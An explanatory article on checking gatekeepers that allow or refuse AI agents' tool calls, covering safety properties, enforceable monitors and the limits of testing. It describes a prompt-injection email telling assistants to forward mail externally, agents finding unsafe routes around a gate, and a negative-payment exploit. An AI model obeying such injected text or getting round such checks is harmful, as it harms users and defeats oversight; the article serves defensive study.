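# Formal verification and testing of safety properties in AI agent software

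## AI agents, gatekeepers and two ways of checking them

Testing and formal verification are two ways of checking whether a program behaves as its makers want. A tester runs the program on chosen inputs and looks at the results. In formal verification, someone proves mathematically that the program, or a model of it, meets a precise statement of what it must do, and a machine checks the proof. Engineers already use both methods on computer chips, cryptographic protocols and operating systems. AI agents have created a new use for them, because agents now send email, change databases and spend money, and many companies put a component between the agent and its tools to allow or refuse each action. The two methods establish different things about that component.

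### How an agent works

An agent is a program in which an AI model, running in a loop, chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses nearly the same definition in *Agent Safety is a Box*. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and produces text. A tool is ordinary software with a name and a list of inputs, such as a "send email" function that needs an address and a message.

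Google Cloud's *Overview* of its policy service for agents describes the cycle in which an agent uses tools. The agent program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The program calls the tool and sends the result back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model has enough information to answer.

The model can change things outside the conversation only through its tools. What the tools return becomes part of the model's input, so outsiders can use that content to give the model instructions. In Google Cloud's example, a user called Jordan asks an agent to read new email each morning and process what it can. Someone else sends Jordan a message telling "assistants" to forward every incoming email to an outside address without telling the user. Depending on the agent's design, the model may follow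 those instructions and call the email tool. Security researchers call this prompt injection. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* concludes that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted actor, since LLMs do not reliably separate commands from data.

### Where the gatekeeper sits

A gatekeeper is a component that receives each action an agent proposes and allows or refuses it before it takes effect. AWS puts one in a gateway between the agent and its remote tools, so a call reaches the tool only if the rules permit it. Google's gateway acts a step earlier, intercepting the model's reply on its way back to the agent program. If the proposed call is denied, the gateway replaces it with a message giving the reason, and the model can try something else.

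Brooker argues for a check outside the agent because people want agents to solve problems nobody planned for. Training and careful prompts help, but it is hard to get strong guarantees about what such a flexible problem-solver will "think". An outside check limits the agent's actions without restricting its reasoning. If the check ensures that no refund exceeds the purchase price and that each order gets at most one refund, the shop knows the most it can lose in refunds, whatever text an attacker has slipped into the model's input. This depends on the agent having no other route to the refund tool. In the set-up Brooker describes, network controls stop the agent from sending traffic anywhere except the gateway.

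### Rules or a model

A rule-based gatekeeper is ordinary code. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) defines such a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". It is deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer, and it makes no calls to a model. AWS writes its rules in Cedar, a small language for authorization. One of Brooker's examples permits a refund only when a particular user makes the request and the amount is under 500. Cedar refuses anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides one that permits it. The language has no loops, so every evaluation finishes.

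A deterministic gate can still let a call through unchecked. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* are "fail-open", meaning that if a gate's code crashes, the surrounding software records the error and lets the call through. The designers chose this so that bugs in the gates would not block harmless calls. A "fail-closed" design, which blocks the call when the gate crashes, would suit a gatekeeper for payments better.

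In a model-based gatekeeper, an AI model decides whether to allow each call. Google's customers write their rules in plain English, such as "the agent must not automatically process refunds above $75." When the agent proposes a call, an LLM reads it together with the rules, the user's request and the conversation so far, and returns ALLOW or DENY. By default it also judges whether the call fits what the user asked for, so a request to summarize a calendar would not justify sending an email. This kind of judgment is hard to write as a fixed rule, which is the main reason to use a model. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a reviewer of this type. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that, compared with traditional security systems, it gives up determinism for expressivity.

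The two methods also differ in how much computation they need at run time. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that uses an LLM once, to turn a written policy into rules, and then applies the rules without an LLM. In a comparison on an airline's policy, a model-based checker needed 347 LLM calls over 250 simulated conversations, one for each decision that would change the state of the system. The compiled rules needed no LLM calls and took about three microseconds per decision.

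Both kinds came into wide use during 2026. AWS announced the Cedar-based layer in March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), and OpenAI released its reviewer in April. In August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a model-based classifier became the standard permission check for new sessions on several plans of the company's coding agent, though users' fixed permission rules still ran first in most cases. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* that Google's service was in preview in November. The companies make different claims for these products. AWS writes that organizations need "mathematical certainty" about their policies and offers automated reasoning to provide it. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect model-based reviewers ever to provide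 deterministic guarantees.

### Gatekeepers and verifiers

A verifier accepts or rejects an object, such as a proof, a plan or an answer, as meeting a stated condition. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) write an agent's plan as a sequence of actions, π = (a₁, …, aₙ), and ask whether it satisfies a safety property φ. A program that takes the whole sequence and returns yes or no is a verifier, and its answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. A gatekeeper instead receives a₁, such as a request to send an email, and has to allow or refuse it, perhaps without any information about a₂. Its decision takes effect directly, so the email is sent if the gatekeeper allows it.

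A gatekeeper can work with a verifier by requiring each risky action to come with a proof that it is harmless, then passing the proof to the verifier. The field uses these terms loosely, though. The "LLM verifier" in *NOMOS* evaluates tool calls one at a time, so it is a gatekeeper as defined here.

### A gatekeeper for payments

Suppose a company lets an agent buy things on its behalf, up to a limit of 100,000 cents, or $1,000. Every payment the agent proposes goes first to a gatekeeper, which keeps a running total called `spent`:

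```
limit = 100000          (in cents)
spent = 0

when the agent asks to pay an amount a:
    if spent + a <= limit:
        approve the payment
        spent = spent + a
    otherwise:
        refuse the payment
```

The property the company wants is that the money paid out never exceeds the limit. If the agent asks to pay 60,000 cents, the gatekeeper approves and `spent` becomes 60,000. A request for 50,000 would bring the total to 110,000, so the gatekeeper refuses it and `spent` stays at 60,000. A request for 40,000 brings the total to exactly 100,000, so the gatekeeper approves it. After that, the gatekeeper refuses any request to pay more, even one cent.

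AWS sells a service built on much the same idea. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* explains that an agent can misread a response as permission to spend, or pay twice because of an unexpected retry. The agent's payments therefore take place within a session that can have a spending cap and an expiry time. The service checks each payment before signing it and rejects any that would push the session's total spending past the cap. The sample code in AWS's *Create a payment session* sets a cap of $100 and reads back the amount spent so far.

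### Tests, specifications and proofs

A test is an input or series of inputs to a program, with a rule for judging the result. To use the requests above as a test, the tester starts afresh, asks for 60,000, 50,000, 40,000 and 1 in that order, and expects the program to approve the first, refuse the second, approve the third and refuse the fourth. A test suite is a finite set of tests. For a model-based gatekeeper, a suite usually consists of many example actions that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The testers count the false negatives (harmful actions that the gatekeeper allows) and the false positives (harmless actions that it refuses). Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish such rates.

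A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. "The money paid out never exceeds the limit" is a good start, but a proof needs more. CyBOK's *Formal Methods for Security*, part of a reference work on cybersecurity, lists what a security proof requires in precise form: the system at a chosen level of detail, the adversarial environment it operates in, and the properties it should have. For the payments gatekeeper, the system might be the pseudocode above or the finished program running on a server. The environment covers which requests can arrive and in what order, including requests from an agent that an attacker has taken over. One way to state the property is that after any number of requests, the approved amounts add up to no more than the limit:

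a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ ≤ 100,000

where a₁ to aₖ are the payments approved so far.

Formal verification means proving that the system has the property. The entry *formal verification* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as a systematic process that uses mathematical reasoning and proofs to verify that a system satisfies its "desired properties, behavior, or specification". According to *Formal verification* from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, tests examine a finite set of executions, while a proof covers all possible behaviours within the assumptions of the formal model. Even for a program this small, if each request is a whole number of cents from 1 to 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ different series of three requests. No test suite will run them all, but a proof can cover them and every longer series.

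### The main kinds of proof tool

Proof assistants, such as Lean and Coq, are programs for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. A person or an AI model supplies the argument, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts it only if every step follows by the rules of the logic. These tools can handle a very wide range of mathematical statements, but somebody has to find the proof.

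Automatic solvers require less manual work. The most common kind in software verification is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which takes a formula about data such as integers, lists and text strings and searches for values that make it true. To prove a property, an engineer has the solver search for values that would violate it. If the solver establishes that none exist, the property holds. If it finds some, they are a counterexample. On hard problems, it may stop without an answer. AWS applies this kind of automated reasoning to Cedar rules, after turning each rule into a formula. One faulty rule in its examples permits refunds only to customers who are in the Gold and Platinum tiers at once, and the analysis detects that no request could ever satisfy it. In another example, an edit to a rule on bulk discounts adds a condition that narrows an exception. Although the added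 condition seems to make the rule stricter, the new rule allows an order for 73 limited-edition items that the old one would have blocked. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, also relies on a solver. The programmer writes the specification next to the code, and the tool generates the solver queries.

Model checkers, such as SPIN and NuSMV, explore every state that a model of a system can reach. The model usually has finitely many states. For the payments gatekeeper, a simple model checker would start with `spent` at 0, try each request the model permits, and repeat this from each new value of `spent` until no new values appeared. If it reached a state that broke the property, it would print the trace, the sequence of steps that led there. The number of states grows very quickly as engineers add parts to the model, which makes larger models difficult to check. Abstract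 interpretation, which IEEE also lists among the principal techniques, overestimates the set of values a program's variables can take. If that whole set is within bounds, the program stays within bounds too.

### Other things that "verify" can mean

Software engineers used "verification" in a broader sense long before anyone built AI agents. The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) uses it for activities associated with proving that software matches its specification. In ordinary engineering practice, those activities include testing and careful reading. Teaching slides from UC Irvine distinguish verification ("Am I building the product right?") from validation ("Am I building the right product?"), using definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm.

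A proof that the payments gatekeeper meets its specification can't show that $1,000 is a sensible limit, or that the company wanted a single limit for all time rather than one per month. Validation gets harder when a model writes the specification. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in English, has an LLM translate it into Cedar, and then analyzes the result to catch rules that permit everything or nothing. A consistent rule with a limit of 5,000 would pass those checks even if the administrator meant 500. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of LLM translations from English into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning.

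Certification is an official statement that a product meets a standard. It may rest on tests, documents and audits, with or without a proof. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, the highest assurance level requires formal methods, but a product can be certified at a lower level without a proof. Makers of AI benchmarks generally call a set of questions "verified" when people have read the questions and judged them clear and answerable. This is a useful check on the questions, but it doesn't show whether a system that scores well on them is safe.

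Product documentation can make the distinction even less clear. Google Cloud writes that its policy engine "verifies" that a proposed call matches the user's intent, but in this step an LLM reads the conversation and judges whether the call matches.

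## Safety properties and which of them a gatekeeper can enforce

The payments gatekeeper's rule, that approved amounts never add up to more than 100,000 cents, is a safety property in the exact sense that computer scientists use the term. A gatekeeper that works by refusing actions can enforce only safety properties. Many rules people want an agent to follow are of another type, or are too vague to classify until someone defines their terms.

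### Safety and liveness

A property here is the set of all traces (sequences of states or actions) that follow a rule. A system has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction between safety and liveness in 1977. Informally, a safety property rules out some "bad thing". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a formal definition that later authors widely accept. They treat every trace as infinite, repeating the last state forever if the program stops. A property P is a safety property if, for every trace σ outside P, there is a number i ≥ 0 such that

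σᵢβ is outside P for every infinite sequence β

where σᵢ is the first i states of σ, and σᵢβ is those states followed by β. So every violation shows after finitely many steps, and no continuation can repair it.

Suppose a faulty payments gatekeeper approves 60,000 cents and then 50,000. The total of 110,000 exceeds the limit, so every trace that begins with these two approvals breaks the rule. A refund the next day would not undo the violation, because the rule limits the sum of all approved payments, and a refund does not reduce that sum.

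Unlike the everyday sense of "safety", the technical sense does not depend on harm. "The agent never sends email on a Tuesday" is a safety property, although a violation might harm nobody. Lives may depend on the property "a gas-leak warning eventually reaches the operator", but it is not a safety property.

The gas-leak rule is a liveness property, which requires some "good thing" to happen eventually. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a trace in P. "The agent eventually finishes the task" is a liveness property because, however long the agent has run, it might still finish, so no finite part of a trace can show a violation. Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property. A trace with 50 tool calls and no result has already violated "The agent finishes within 50 tool calls".

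Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "buy the laptop without going over the limit" combines "never go over the limit" with "eventually buy the laptop". The payments gatekeeper enforces the limit but does nothing to make the purchase happen.

### Requirements that compare runs

Some requirements concern all of a system's possible runs together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example that a service's mean response time over all runs should be under one second. A slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough, so runs cannot be judged one at a time. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty and define it as a set of sets of traces. Each inner set contains every trace that one acceptable system can produce.

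The standard example from security is non-interference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that commands from users with a high security clearance not affect what users with a low clearance observe. For each trace the system produces, it must also be able to produce one with the same public events but no secret commands. A single trace does not show whether the other one is possible.

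Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply the idea to an AI scheduling assistant. The assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. Two weeks can have the same free slots even though a busy block is an ordinary meeting in one and a confidential job interview in the other. If the assistant offers Wednesday in one week and Thursday in the other because of the interview, its offers depend on information it should not use, even though each message only proposes a time when the user is free.

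Non-interference is a demanding standard for agents. *PACE* (2026), which presents a defence for tool-using agents, uses a probabilistic version of it as a point of comparison but does not claim to achieve it.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching the steps of one run and stopping the program just before a violation. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. A gatekeeper usually refuses a call and lets the agent try something else, but Schneider argued that giving a monitor this option does not change which rules it can enforce. His argument starts from three limits on the monitor's information.

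The monitor observes only one run, so its decision can't depend on what the program would have done with other inputs. It can therefore enforce only rules that each run passes or fails by itself, which excludes non-interference.

The monitor also has no access to future actions. Under the rule "every payment is followed by a confirmation", a trace that ends just after a payment breaks the rule, though a confirmation may still come. The monitor can't allow the payment in the hope of a later confirmation, because the run might end first. It has to reject any unacceptable partial trace, along with every possible continuation of that trace.

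Finally, the monitor must reject a bad trace after a finite number of steps. The rule "the agent eventually finishes the task" doesn't meet this condition, because an agent that hasn't finished by a given step could still finish later.

A rule that fits all three limits is a safety property. Schneider's result is therefore that no monitor of this kind can exactly enforce a rule that is not a safety property. The result does not cover tools that analyse a program's code before it runs, because they have information about other possible runs.

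The monitor for a rule that qualifies can be simple. For Schneider's example, "no message after a file read", the monitor needs two states, one before any file read and one after. In the second state, it blocks every attempt to send. The payments gatekeeper works the same way, with the running total `spent` as its state.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a version of the result for gates on agents' tool calls. Leaving aside rules that no behaviour could satisfy, a gate can block every violation without interfering with any compliant run only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute whether the history so far is still acceptable. Developers of current agent monitors accept the same limit. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitor for rules about whole sequences of tool calls, cites Schneider's result as the theoretical bound on what such a monitor can enforce.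 (A later section covers the languages in which people write these rules.)

A gatekeeper can't enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment and can't be undone, but a monitor can't prevent it because it can't stop time from passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program. Similarly, a gatekeeper could enforce "the agent finishes within 50 tool calls" by cutting the agent off after 49, though this would leave the task unfinished.

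*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One rule in the paper forbids logins for at least three units of time after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule because it can prevent logins, even though it can't prevent the failure or the passage of time. Another rule requires a delivery within three units of time of each request. A monitor can't enforce that rule, because the passage of time is what finally breaks it. Similarly, an agent's gatekeeper can refuse a tool call, but it can't stop a price from changing or an email from arriving.

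### Delaying and editing actions

A monitor can enforce more properties if it can hold actions back or add its own. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such monitors as "edit automata". An edit automaton can suppress an action that might turn out to be illegal while letting the program continue as if the action had happened. If later actions make the whole sequence legal, the automaton releases everything it held back. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes permanent only once the group is complete.

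With this method, a monitor can enforce "every payment is followed by a confirmation" by holding each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releasing both. Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any infinite renewal property, meaning one in which an infinite trace is legal exactly when it has infinitely many legal prefixes. This holds if doing nothing is legal and the monitor can compute whether a finite sequence is legal. Infinite renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, but not others, such as the rule that a program with more than one resource must eventually close every resource it opens.

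The method works only for actions that a monitor can convincingly simulate. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't get a reply to an email it has only simulated sending. Many of an agent's tool calls have this problem, because the agent needs the real result to choose its next action. If the confirmation of a payment is a receipt number from the bank, it doesn't exist until the bank has received the payment. Ray uses the payment rule as an example of one that an edit automaton can enforce but a gate in front of irreversible actions can't. A designer can often avoid the difficulty by requiring approval before payment, because "no payment without an earlier approval" is a safety property that an ordinary gatekeeper can enforce.

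### The reference monitor

All these results assume that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the program can't interfere with the monitor. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, gave engineers what became the standard list of necessary conditions. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel was most concerned about a malicious user who had legitimate access to the machine and could run programs. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions poses a similar threat, since it has legitimate access to its tools.

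The panel proposed a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing. In the payments example, the agent must have no way to change `spent` or `limit`.
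- The system must always invoke it. Security engineers now call this complete mediation. If some programs can skip the check, Anderson wrote, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. An agent that has the company's card number and a web browser can pay without going through the gatekeeper at all.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in every case.

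Anderson applied the conditions to a commercial system of the time, the Honeywell 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed input or output, the operating system performed it with that check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the mechanism. If the operating system is counted as part of the mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Security teams had also broken into the system several times, so it was not tamper-proof either.

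Gatekeepers for agents can fail in the same ways. The fail-open gates from the previous section stop providing complete mediation whenever they crash. A model-based gatekeeper doesn't meet the size condition, since nobody can yet analyse a large language model completely. The pseudocode for the payments gatekeeper is easily small enough, but the components that store `spent` and route payments to the gatekeeper must meet the condition too.

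### Four rules for an agent

**"Never pay more than the limit"** is almost a safety property already. Someone only has to specify the period and whose payments count. Ray uses a version with a separate cap for each recipient each day. The gate keeps one counter for each recipient-day pair and takes the date from a trusted clock.

Defining a payment is harder. Schneider warned that "no message after a file read" means what people intend only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. Similarly, an agent might spend money by starting a subscription or renting a server. The gatekeeper also tracks only the amounts it approves, so if a merchant later charges more, the total paid may exceed the limit even though the approved total does not. The company can specify and enforce a rule about approvals, but it needs some guarantee from the payment service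 to apply the same rule to the money paid out.

**"Never send data derived from a secret file."** On a strict reading of "derived", this rule means that the file's contents must not influence anything that leaves the system. That is a form of non-interference, so no monitor of single runs can enforce exactly this rule. Pandey and colleagues prove a stronger result for rules like the one about the calendar: a monitor of single runs that never raises a false alarm also detects no violations. Only a difference between two runs can break such a rule, so a compliant assistant could have produced any single run that the monitor flags.

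A monitor can instead enforce a stricter safety property. "Send nothing after reading the secret file" would work, but it would also block messages that have nothing to do with the file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a more selective method for agents that run commands on a computer. The monitor attaches a sensitivity label to each file and updates the labels as data moves. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a secret inventory of servers into the report file, then runs the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the copy changed the report's label to "sensitive". The monitor can't tell exactly how data moves inside a program, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, the monitor gives the second file the label of the first, even if the script copied nothing.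 This causes some false positives, but it keeps the monitor from missing a flow between files it tracks.

Labels are harder to maintain when data passes through a language model. As *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains, traditional methods follow values through a program's memory, but an agent may paraphrase, summarize or translate what it has read. One cautious solution, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives each model output the combined labels of everything in the model's input. Once the agent reads a secret file, all its messages count as secret for as long as the file stays in the input. The paper acknowledges that this may be overly conservative.

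The rule "ask before deleting" needs several definitions before it describes a set of traces. "Deleting" may or may not include overwriting a file, which destroys its contents, or moving it to a recycle bin, which doesn't. "Ask" presumably means "ask and receive a yes", since otherwise an agent could ask and delete the file without waiting. The definitions must also specify whether one approval covers one file or a whole folder, and whether it expires. The rule might then become "no deletion of a file without an earlier, unused approval for that file", which is a safety property.

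Whether the gatekeeper can tell that the user has approved depends on how the user answers. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) separates facts that software can compute directly from the system's records from facts that a language model has to extract from text. The first type includes whether an earlier step created a need for the user's approval that is still outstanding. If the user approves by pressing a button, the gatekeeper can rely on a record of this type. If the user writes "sure, get rid of the old ones", a model has to decide which files that covers, and the guarantee depends on the model interpreting the message correctly. The gatekeeper must also be sure that the approval came from the user. Anderson's conditions don't cover this, because the reference monitor assumes that users have already been identified.

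**"Do no harm"** doesn't specify a set of traces, because it leaves harm undefined. Many definitions of harm depend on facts the gatekeeper doesn't have. When an agent proposes to email a document, the gatekeeper has the text and the address, but the harm depends on what the recipient does next. On one common view, harming people means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so checking for harm requires comparing the actual run with one that never took place. Blocking an action can also cause harm, for example when the agent is trying to order medicine.

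Narrower rules can have the same problem. One of Ray's examples forbids emailing personal information to anyone not on an approved list. A program can check the list exactly, but only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can decide whether a text contains personal information. A proof about such a gatekeeper can show at most that it acts correctly if the judge is right. Companies therefore replace "do no harm" with rules that a gatekeeper can check. A later section discusses how much real harm those rules cover.

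### The gatekeeper that refuses everything

The following gatekeeper also keeps the company's spending under $1,000:

```
when the agent asks to pay an amount a:
    refuse the payment
```

A gatekeeper that refuses every action allows no payments, so the total stays at zero. It also enforces every other safety property that a gatekeeper can enforce by refusing actions, as long as the rule permits doing nothing. Schneider noted that ruling out more behaviour never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, and the strictest rule forbids everything. Ruling out behaviour can, however, break non-interference. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly chooses whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The secret has no effect on which outputs are possible, but if the first two options are removed, the system always outputs the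 secret.

Researchers on monitoring therefore want a monitor to be both sound and transparent. It is sound if it lets no violation through, and transparent if it leaves compliant runs unchanged. The gatekeeper that refuses everything is sound but not transparent. For the payments gatekeeper, the company can add transparency to the specification with one line that requires approval whenever `spent + a` is at most `limit`. The gatekeeper that refuses everything violates this rule at the first request within the limit. The rule is also a safety property if the traces include requests and refusals as well as payments, because nothing that happens later can undo a wrongful refusal.

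An exact specification of this kind is possible because the acceptable payments can be determined by arithmetic. When the decision depends on a fallible judge, developers have to measure how often the gatekeeper interferes with harmless actions. Ray defines a gate's "utility loss" as the probability that it blocks or changes a proposed action that complies with the rule. The gatekeeper that refuses everything has a utility loss of 100%. Ray also analyses a statistical method that sets a judge's threshold to limit the share of violations the judge misses, and warns that the method may meet its target by blocking everything.

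A gatekeeper can't guarantee that an agent will finish its task, even if it never blocks a harmless action, because finishing a task is a liveness property. Dantas and colleagues recommend measuring the "safe success rate", the share of all tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the safety property. In a study they cite of agents handling transactions, the gatekeeper blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from a single study and needs replication.

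## What passing a finite set of tests proves

Once a company has stated exactly what its gatekeeper must do, the easiest check is to send it some requests and look at the answers. If the tester's expected result is right, a failed test shows that the gatekeeper lacks the required property. A passed test shows only that the gatekeeper behaved correctly for one input, in one state and one environment. Concluding from a suite of passed tests that the gatekeeper never overspends requires a further assumption about the program.

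The state matters because the payments gatekeeper's answer depends on both `spent` and the amount requested. The environment includes the computer and the other software the program relies on. Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, compare 13 software libraries and warn that the same compiled program can give different results on Intel and AMD processors, which implement some instructions differently. A model-based gatekeeper may answer the same request differently on the same machine, so a passed test shows only that it answered correctly in that run.

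### Twenty tests that miss a fault

Here is a sensible suite of 20 tests for the payments gatekeeper. Each test starts with `spent` at 0, and the tester expects an approval whenever the total stays within 100,000 cents and a refusal otherwise.

| Requests, in cents | Tests |
|---|---|
| A single request for 1; 50,000; 99,999; 100,000; 100,001; or 250,000 | 6 |
| Two requests that reach the limit exactly: 50,000 and 50,000; 60,000 and 40,000; 99,999 and 1; 1 and 99,999 | 4 |
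| Two requests that go one cent over: 50,000 and 50,001; 60,000 and 40,001; 99,999 and 2; 100,000 and 1 | 4 |
| A refusal followed by a smaller request: 60,000, 50,000, 40,000 and 1; 70,000, 40,000 and 30,000; 100,001 and 100,000 | 3 |
| A long series up to the limit, then one more request: ten of 10,000, then 10,000; a hundred of 1,000, then 1; a thousand of 100, then 1 | 3 |

The pseudocode passes all 20 tests. But every amount in the suite is positive, and the pseudocode never checks the sign of `a`. Suppose the agent first asks to pay −50,000 cents. The new total is below the limit, so the gatekeeper approves the request and sets `spent` to −50,000. The agent then asks to pay 150,000. This brings the total to exactly 100,000, so the gatekeeper approves it too. If the payment service ignores the negative payment, since it can't collect $500 from a merchant that way, $1,500 leaves the account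 against a limit of $1,000. An attacker in control of the agent could start with a larger negative amount and spend even more.

Running this sequence as a test would reveal the fault only if the tester had the right expected result. The formula in the first section, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ ≤ 100,000, still holds here, because −50,000 + 150,000 = 100,000. A tester who applied that formula would record a pass. The test fails if the tester counts the money that actually leaves the account. (An attempt to prove that this amount stays within the limit exposes the same fault, as a later section explains.)

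### Dijkstra's argument

Edsger Dijkstra gave the best-known statement of testing's limits in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), where he concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The notes date from August 1969, and their second edition from April 1970. He made the same point at a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969 (Buxton and Randell, 1970).

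Dijkstra's example was a circuit in a computer at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny share of them in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right.

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

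1. A test suite is finite.
2. The program has to handle more inputs than the suite contains.
3. For any input outside the suite, some program passes every test and gives a wrong answer on that input.
4. Therefore, the test results alone can't rule out a wrong answer on any untested input.

Programs like those the third premise describes are easy to write. One example is a correct gatekeeper with an added line that approves every request from the 1,002nd onwards. The longest of the 20 tests has 1,001 requests, so this gatekeeper passes the whole suite. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) use the same construction in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* to show that no finite suite can detect every possible faulty implementation of a specification.

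A program can fit its tests too closely by accident and in ways that aren't obvious, especially if its author could see the tests. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) warns that if an AI agent writing an access policy "overfits" it to the existing tests, the policy may pass them and still fail badly in production.

### Tests plus an assumption

The main objection to Dijkstra's argument is that the tester usually knows something about the program, so the program is not arbitrary. The tests and that knowledge together can amount to a proof.

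Suppose a tester has read the gatekeeper's code and knows that it approves a request exactly when `spent + a` is at most some fixed whole number c, but c is in a settings file that the tester can't open. Two tests are enough to find it. If a fresh gatekeeper approves 100,000, then c is at least 100,000. If a fresh gatekeeper refuses 100,001, then c is less than 100,001. So c is 100,000, and the tester now knows what the gatekeeper will decide for every total and every amount. (The negative payment still gets through, because the fault is in the comparison itself and not in c.)

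Dijkstra accepted this kind of reasoning. His argument applied to a program treated as a "black box", meaning that the tester ignores its internal structure. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he described studying a program's structure until one is convinced that if certain cases work, all the others must too. He thought that in well-structured programs, reasoning could eventually reduce the number of necessary tests to zero. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on his remark, describes a common version of the method, in which the tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that if the program is right for one member of a class, it is right for all of them, and then tests one member of each class.

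Vaandrager and Melse use the term "fault domain" for the set of programs that the tester considers possible. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every program in the domain that passes the suite behaves as specified on all inputs. Passing a complete suite therefore proves that a program is correct if the program belongs to the domain, and the tester has to justify that assumption by some means other than the tests.

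### Trying every input

If a program has finitely many possible inputs, a tester may be able to test them all. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal, 2025) gives the number of finite values in each common floating-point format, which is the most tests that a function of one number could need. The table below compares three of these counts with some for the payments gatekeeper and Dijkstra's multiplier, and shows how long the tests would take at a million per second.

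| What the tester tries | Number of tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Every 16-bit floating-point number | 63,488 | under 0.1 seconds |
| Every 32-bit floating-point number | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 71 minutes |
| Every running total with every amount up to 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| Every series of three such amounts | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| Every pair of 27-bit integers | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 570 years |
| Every 64-bit floating-point number | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 580,000 years |

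Using more machines shortens the times proportionally, but each additional payment in a series multiplies the number of cases by 100,000. Gladman and colleagues tested 32-bit functions of one number on every possible input, but doing the same for functions of two numbers, which have up to 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs, was beyond academic resources.

The row for running totals shows how a little reasoning can make an exhaustive test feasible. The pseudocode's answer depends only on `spent` and `a`. If the gatekeeper makes the right decision and stores the right new total for each combination of the 100,001 totals and 100,000 amounts, it is right at every step of a series of any length. This assumes that nothing else affects the answer and that no other amount can reach the gatekeeper. Reading the code can justify the first assumption, and an earlier check that rejects all other amounts can justify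 the second. Without that check, all 10 billion tests would pass and the negative payment would still work. Testing every signed 32-bit whole number as a first request would take about 72 minutes and reveal the problem, since the gatekeeper approves all the negative ones.

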